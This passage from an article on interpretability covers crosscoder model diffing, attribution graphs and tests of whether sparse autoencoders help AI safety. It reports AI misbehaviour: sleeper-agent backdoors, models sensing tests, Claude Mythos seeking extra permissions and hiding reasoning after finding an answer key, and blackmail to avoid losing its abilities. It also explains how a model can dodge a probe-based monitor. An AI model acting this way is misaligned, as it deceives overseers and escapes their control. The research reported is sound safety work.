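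The other problem involves concepts that are equally strong in both models. One shared feature with directions of length 1 adds λ(1 + 1) to the loss. Two exclusive features, one for each model, add λ + λ, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent the crosscoder from splitting one concept into a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

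To detect these errors, they freely rescaled each supposedly chat-only feature and measured how well it could explain the base model's activations. In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B with the L1 penalty, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of examples, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features included one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

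The group also added features to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half of the features they tested closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions at the start of a reply, while the less exclusive half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, ranking features by exclusivity did not identify the important ones. The three neat groups that Anthropic saw in Sonnet are therefore weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed, although nobody has run this test on Sonnet. Even with BatchTopK, all the features combined closed only 59% of the gap over full replies, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

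Anthropic had meanwhile tried diffing without a crosscoder. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on the original model and trained it further on the sleeper agent's activations and training text, introducing the two in either order. They then looked for features whose directions turned sharply both when the model changed and when the text changed. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 such features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these features produced the behaviour without the deployment tag.

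In a control that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17%, because the new text alone changed the features. Steering with those features did not produce the behaviour. The method is therefore good at finding candidates but poor at ruling out false ones. It also requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model.

### A "diff" tool for new models

New models often have no earlier version to serve as a baseline. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) apply crosscoders to models with different architectures in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which Anthropic publicised that March in a post called *A "diff" tool for AI*. They divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The features reserved for A are not used to reconstruct B, so they do not have to compete with shared features for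 places in the dictionary.

In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. The researchers think this is a good trade for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than a false positive. Some false positives are expected because the design fixes the number of exclusive features before anyone knows how much the models differ.

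The paper compares Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. The exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen-based models, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. Steering the party feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Amplifying the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no interpretable effect. On Llama and Qwen, a standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the party feature and missed the American exceptionalism feature.

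Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer features, and steered both models. Features from the reserved sections more often failed to have the same effect in the other model. This makes the result more credible than if the features were exclusive only by design. Still, people familiar with Chinese models would have expected the party feature, and the method is meant to find differences nobody thought to test for.

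### From crosscoders to circuits

A diff still only lists features, and to trace a computation, researchers also need to know how an MLP layer turns some features into others. An SAE doesn't capture this because it describes only the activations at one point. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can replace the layer's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine this with the crosscoder's use of several layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

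*f*ₗ = JumpReLU(*W*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*f*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*f*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*f*ₗ

Here *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer *l*, and *D*ₖₗ converts the features of layer *k* into their contribution to that output. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

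Half is too low for studying individual answers, so the team builds a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the reconstruction errors, which makes the output match exactly. It also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from each earlier one. With the patterns fixed, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and the tokens themselves. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight. A diagram of these contributions, called an attribution graph, can have millions of connections, so the team prunes it to the most influential ones and groups similar features by hand.

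### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. In one example, Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

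In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the longer route in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

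The swap is strong evidence for an intermediate step. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no reason to expect "California" features to make it produce California's capital. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. The swap goes further than steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature because it tests a predicted chain of steps, not just one feature's label.

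This example was also chosen from among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The third premise therefore holds for particular computations, but the method cannot yet explain every answer the model gives.

### Where the explanations run out

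Unexplained error is one reason for the failures. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. In a graph, this error appears as nodes that influence features but have no explanation of their own. When the team gave Haiku a request for malware with some words scrambled, almost every node on those words was an error node, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

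Attention is a larger gap, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which of three years the Second World War ended in, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features active just after the letter B, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The team found many prompts where this made its graphs "essentially useless".

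Explaining an attention pattern would require considering pairs of features, one at each of two tokens. If each token has about 100 active features, every two tokens have about 10,000 pairs. Attention superposition may make this harder. An attention layer consists of several units called heads, and studying them one at a time could be misleading if a behaviour is spread over many of them.

Researchers would also like a single circuit diagram that holds for all prompts, but interference makes this difficult. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, any two have a dot product of −1/2. A later feature that takes its input along *d*₁ is therefore also connected to *d*₂, even if the two features are never active together and the connection never matters. With millions of features, many of the largest weights can come from such interference. The team filtered them by favoring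 connections between features that are active at the same time. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it hides inhibition, where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

A replacement model may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's, and this is the hardest limit to remove. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing activations in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

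The simplicity that makes crosscoders attractive can cause such a mismatch. For an analogy about capitals, transcoders trained separately on each layer showed a chain of "Copenhagen" features, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. If the original model uses that reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about how it works. Tests like the California swap guard against this, but the team has to repeat them for each new mechanism it claims to have found.

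Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders to compare features from the middle layers of two models, and checked the features by steering. They did not trace how either model computes those features, so these limits remain. Ameisen and colleagues proposed training replacement models directly for faithfulness, and learning interpretable replacements for attention layers as well as MLPs.

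## Whether features make AI systems safer

The fourth premise of Anthropic's case is that explaining how a model computes makes AI safer. The argument is that testing a model's behaviour cannot rule out deception, because a deceptive model would try to pass the tests. On this argument, a model's features reveal what it represents, including things it leaves out of its answers, so researchers who inspect the features can find problems that testing misses.

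In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing models for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a survey of interpretability methods, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being in a test 8–17% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions.

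The other two steps are harder to defend. A model needs some representation of lying to follow a novel, so a feature for lying is not evidence that the model lies. Templeton and colleagues make this point and say the more interesting question is when such features activate.

### A complete list or a brain scan

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) set the most ambitious goal, which was to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every input a model could receive, whereas machine learning normally deals with average performance over a range of inputs. Nobody can test every input, but Olah suggested that researchers might be able to go through a complete set of features one by one. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

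Templeton and colleagues describe a similar hope, that interpretability could be a "test set for safety" and show whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. This would work only if features keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs, and one encouraging sign is that features from SAEs trained only on text also responded to images. The bigger obstacle is that the dictionaries for Sonnet were far from complete, so researchers could use them to find a problem in the model but not to prove that it had none.

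Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that has a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, but does not require proof. He would bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He describes a race, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. As evidence of progress he cites "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is the size of the largest dictionary, including its dead features. He also says that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

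In Amodei's analogy, a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Astral Codex Ten illustrates a problem with this using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples of a concept. If developers penalise a model for using the direction a probe detects, but still reward it for tasks where the concept helps, the model can learn to represent the concept in another direction. The second scan might then come back clean even though the model still represents the concept.

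Anthropic has since set more modest targets. In May 2026, it promised in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its assessments of Claude's tendencies would incorporate interpretability findings, with a target date of 1 October. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that such evidence appeared in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. Neither version of the roadmap mentions the 2027 goal, and including evidence in a system card is much less demanding than reliably detecting most problems.

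Within days of Amodei's essay, a critic on an online forum objected that interpretability had shown no obvious advantage in the main experiment he cited. The critic also said that SAEs did worse than simpler and cheaper methods. The evidence on both points is mixed.

### Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found features in Sonnet for security flaws in code, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and steering with these features had the expected effects. Clamping a secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation made Sonnet plan in a scratchpad to lie to the user. Clamping a feature for scam emails could make Sonnet write a scam email, which its safety training normally prevents.

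In one case study, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this, but Sonnet replied that it had. Just before its final reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and said it could not actually forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

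The Sonnet result is better evidence that features can control a model's behavior than that they can detect lies. The team already knew that Sonnet's claim was false, so it did not need the feature to find out. A lie detector would also have to stay inactive when the model is truthful, and testing that takes more than one prompt. Templeton and colleagues write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

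"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared some features with linear probes built from the same few examples used to find the features. The researchers could not interpret any of the probes from the text that activated them, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as expected. The researchers warned that this result might hold only when examples are scarce, and left open whether the features' advantage over probes matters in practice.

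### Steering as a remedy

Later in 2024, Anthropic tested whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. It varied the strength of 29 features related to bias and measured the effects on a bias benchmark and on tests of general ability. Moderate steering changed the bias scores without much loss of ability, and features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives reduced several kinds of bias at once. However, a feature for awareness of gender bias also affected age bias, so a feature's label is not enough to predict the side effects of steering it.

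Developers also have easier ways to change a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods of making Google's Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result for SAEs, reporting that they can outperform simple baselines on the same benchmark, which it ran on two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

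Such disagreements may arise because the results of steering depend heavily on which feature the researcher picks. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic describes two features that both seemed to stand for "green" and were active when a model named the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it when the question was about the hex value of green changed the answer to the code for blue.

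The team then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. It asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the right one. A score of 0 would be perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, only slightly better than guessing, when it was given just the text that most strongly activates each feature, which is the usual basis for labels. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to.

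### Detecting known problems

Safety monitoring often means detecting a problem that developers can already describe, such as a request for help with a weapon. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on such a task. The team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Linear probes did very well, and classifiers built on SAE features did worse. Training SAEs specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but kept them as one of its tools.

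Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 datasets, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected up to 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those features. To test whether adding this method to five standard ones would improve results, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data.

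With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs brought no average improvement when data was scarce or one class was rare. The researchers compared SAE classifiers directly with ordinary probes when training examples were mislabelled or test text differed from the training text, and the SAEs had no advantage. One SAE feature distinguished English sentences containing "living room" from other sentences with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase.

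Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE features in an October 2024 study of classifiers for harmful content. It represented each text by every feature's maximum activation over all the tokens, and for comparison did the same with each dimension of the raw activations. The comparison is weak because a single dimension of the raw activations is unlikely to have a meaning of its own. On 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers using all the tokens beat probes using only the last token 19.6% of the time. When the probes could also learn which tokens to use, the figure fell to 8.7%.

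These results undermine the case for using SAEs as monitors when labelled examples are available. They do not prove that SAEs find the wrong features, since, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

Linear probes have a weakness too. They can fail on new combinations of features when there are more features than dimensions, a problem that *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies. In the earlier example, the three directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ lie 120 degrees apart. Suppose a probe reports the first feature when the dot product of its input with *d*₁ exceeds 1/4. This works when the input is just one of the three directions, since the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. But for the input *d*₁ + 2*d*₂, the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe misses the first feature.

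The simple SAE encoder from that example also fails, because it outputs (0, 3/2, 0) instead of (1, 2, 0). The paper favours sparse coding, which searches for a sparse combination of features separately for each input instead of using a fixed encoder. In a toy experiment, sparse coding recovered all the features in a combination on which even an SAE trained with the correct answers failed. If the result carries over to language models, the encoder is partly responsible for the poor results of SAEs, and the idea of sparse features could still be correct.

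### Finding unknown problems

A common reply to the negative results is that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, whereas a probe needs examples of a known concept. Kantamneni and colleagues grant part of this, noting that a probe finds one direction for a whole task, while an SAE can separate many independent features that contribute to it.

For example, in their own study, one SAE feature often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where they disagreed turned out to be mislabelled. The researchers later found that an ordinary classifier could identify the same errors, so the SAE was not necessary. Still, they first noticed the problem through the SAE, which is what matters when searching for unknown problems.

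The experiment that Amodei cited was a more direct test. Anthropic's researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

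SAEs helped people find something that nobody had told them to look for, but the experiment cannot show how much the SAEs contributed. The three successful teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the training data alone might explain the difference, which partly supports the critic's point. Anthropic had also planted the objective, and a flaw that arises on its own might leave fewer traces in the data.

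Anthropic has since used SAEs on models it was about to release. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it looked for features that had become more active on alignment tests during training. Some of these features concerned fake or suspicious content, and suppressing them made the model misbehave more in some tests. This is close to the safety benefit claimed for SAEs, because a good test score alone would not have shown that the model's good behavior partly depended on its suspicion that the tests were fake. However, the model sometimes stated this suspicion in its output, so the SAE was not the only evidence of it.

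The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. According to Astral Codex Ten, an SAE showed active features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. Suppressing the features for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid. The features helped explain the behaviour, but the effect of suppressing them shows how easily a developer could misread them.

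In a June 2026 update, Anthropic calls SAEs a valuable tool for characterising safety-related behaviour. It says its researchers typically start with a transcript of worrying behaviour and look for important features active in it. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts or trace them in attribution graphs. Used this way, SAEs help diagnose problems that ordinary testing has already found. This is useful, but the third step of the safety argument requires SAEs to find problems that testing misses.

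Open-ended searches are difficult because an ordinary SAE produces a separate set of active features for every token. Even a short transcript can yield thousands of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The June update proposes averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

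Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared turn-averaged features with ordinary ones, using SAEs trained on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. When asked to pick the right turn from ten using the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Averaging therefore loses detail, but that may be acceptable to an auditor who wants to know what went wrong in a long conversation.

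### Methods that do not need SAEs

Much of Anthropic's recent safety work uses methods other than dictionary learning. In April 2026 the company published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers find the direction for an emotion by averaging activations over examples of it, much as they would for a simple probe. In one experiment, Claude learned that it was about to lose its abilities and that the employee responsible was having an affair. Strengthening the direction for desperation made blackmail more likely, while strengthening the one for calm made Claude more likely to accept the decision.

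Dictionary features described the same behaviour in finer detail, but their effects were harder to predict. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic tested several "desperation" features on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a similar blackmail scenario. Only one made the model attempt blackmail. Its connections suggested that it was about acting on desperation, while the others seemed to be about discussing it.

Other new methods describe activations in plain language. Activation oracles, from December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, turn activations into text and then try to reconstruct the activations from that text, as an SAE does from a list of features.

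A broadly similar method produced one of the clearest examples of hidden reasoning in the Mythos system card. The model had come across the answer key to a test, and it gave a correct answer with low confidence. An interpreter trained on its activations described it as choosing low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious.

An AI interpreter is itself a black box, and Astral Codex Ten warns that it tends to guess when it lacks the answer. Olah raised a related concern in 2023, that people who rely on AI to audit AI have to trust the auditor, and that attempts to get around this may make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. SAE features partly avoid this problem because a person can check each one against the text that activates it, although language models usually write the labels.

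The "global workspace" paper of July 2026 uses a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For each token the model could produce, such as "France", the lens measures how small changes in the activations affect the model's tendency to produce it. Averaging these measurements over many prompts gives a direction for that token. This requires no SAE training, and each direction's label is known from the start because it is the token itself. When a question requires a step the model doesn't write out, such as identifying the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" becomes active. If researchers replace it with the direction for "China", the model answers as if the country were China.

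The paper found that Claude can report and reason with only a small set of concepts in this way, and that much more of its processing is automatic. The Jacobian lens therefore leaves most of the model's processing unexplained, and SAEs may still be useful there. Neuronpedia, a public platform for inspecting models, offers the lens and natural language autoencoders alongside its SAE tools.

Anthropic's interpretability team still uses SAEs, but they are no longer at the centre of its published work. In an October 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its research site, the team used SAEs to find features for eyes and other objects drawn in text characters, in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. RSS Parrot's automated feed of the site lists six publications from January to July 2026. Only two, the short updates of May and June, are mainly about SAEs or closely related dictionary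 methods.

In February 2026, Olah wrote on Twitter that the team had trained the largest SAEs to date, across thousands of chips, and had traced computations in frontier models, according to Blockchain.News' *Largest Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Thousands of Chips* (2026). He referred to the 2024 Sonnet study and the 2025 work on circuits, so he may have been describing those projects rather than a new, larger SAE.
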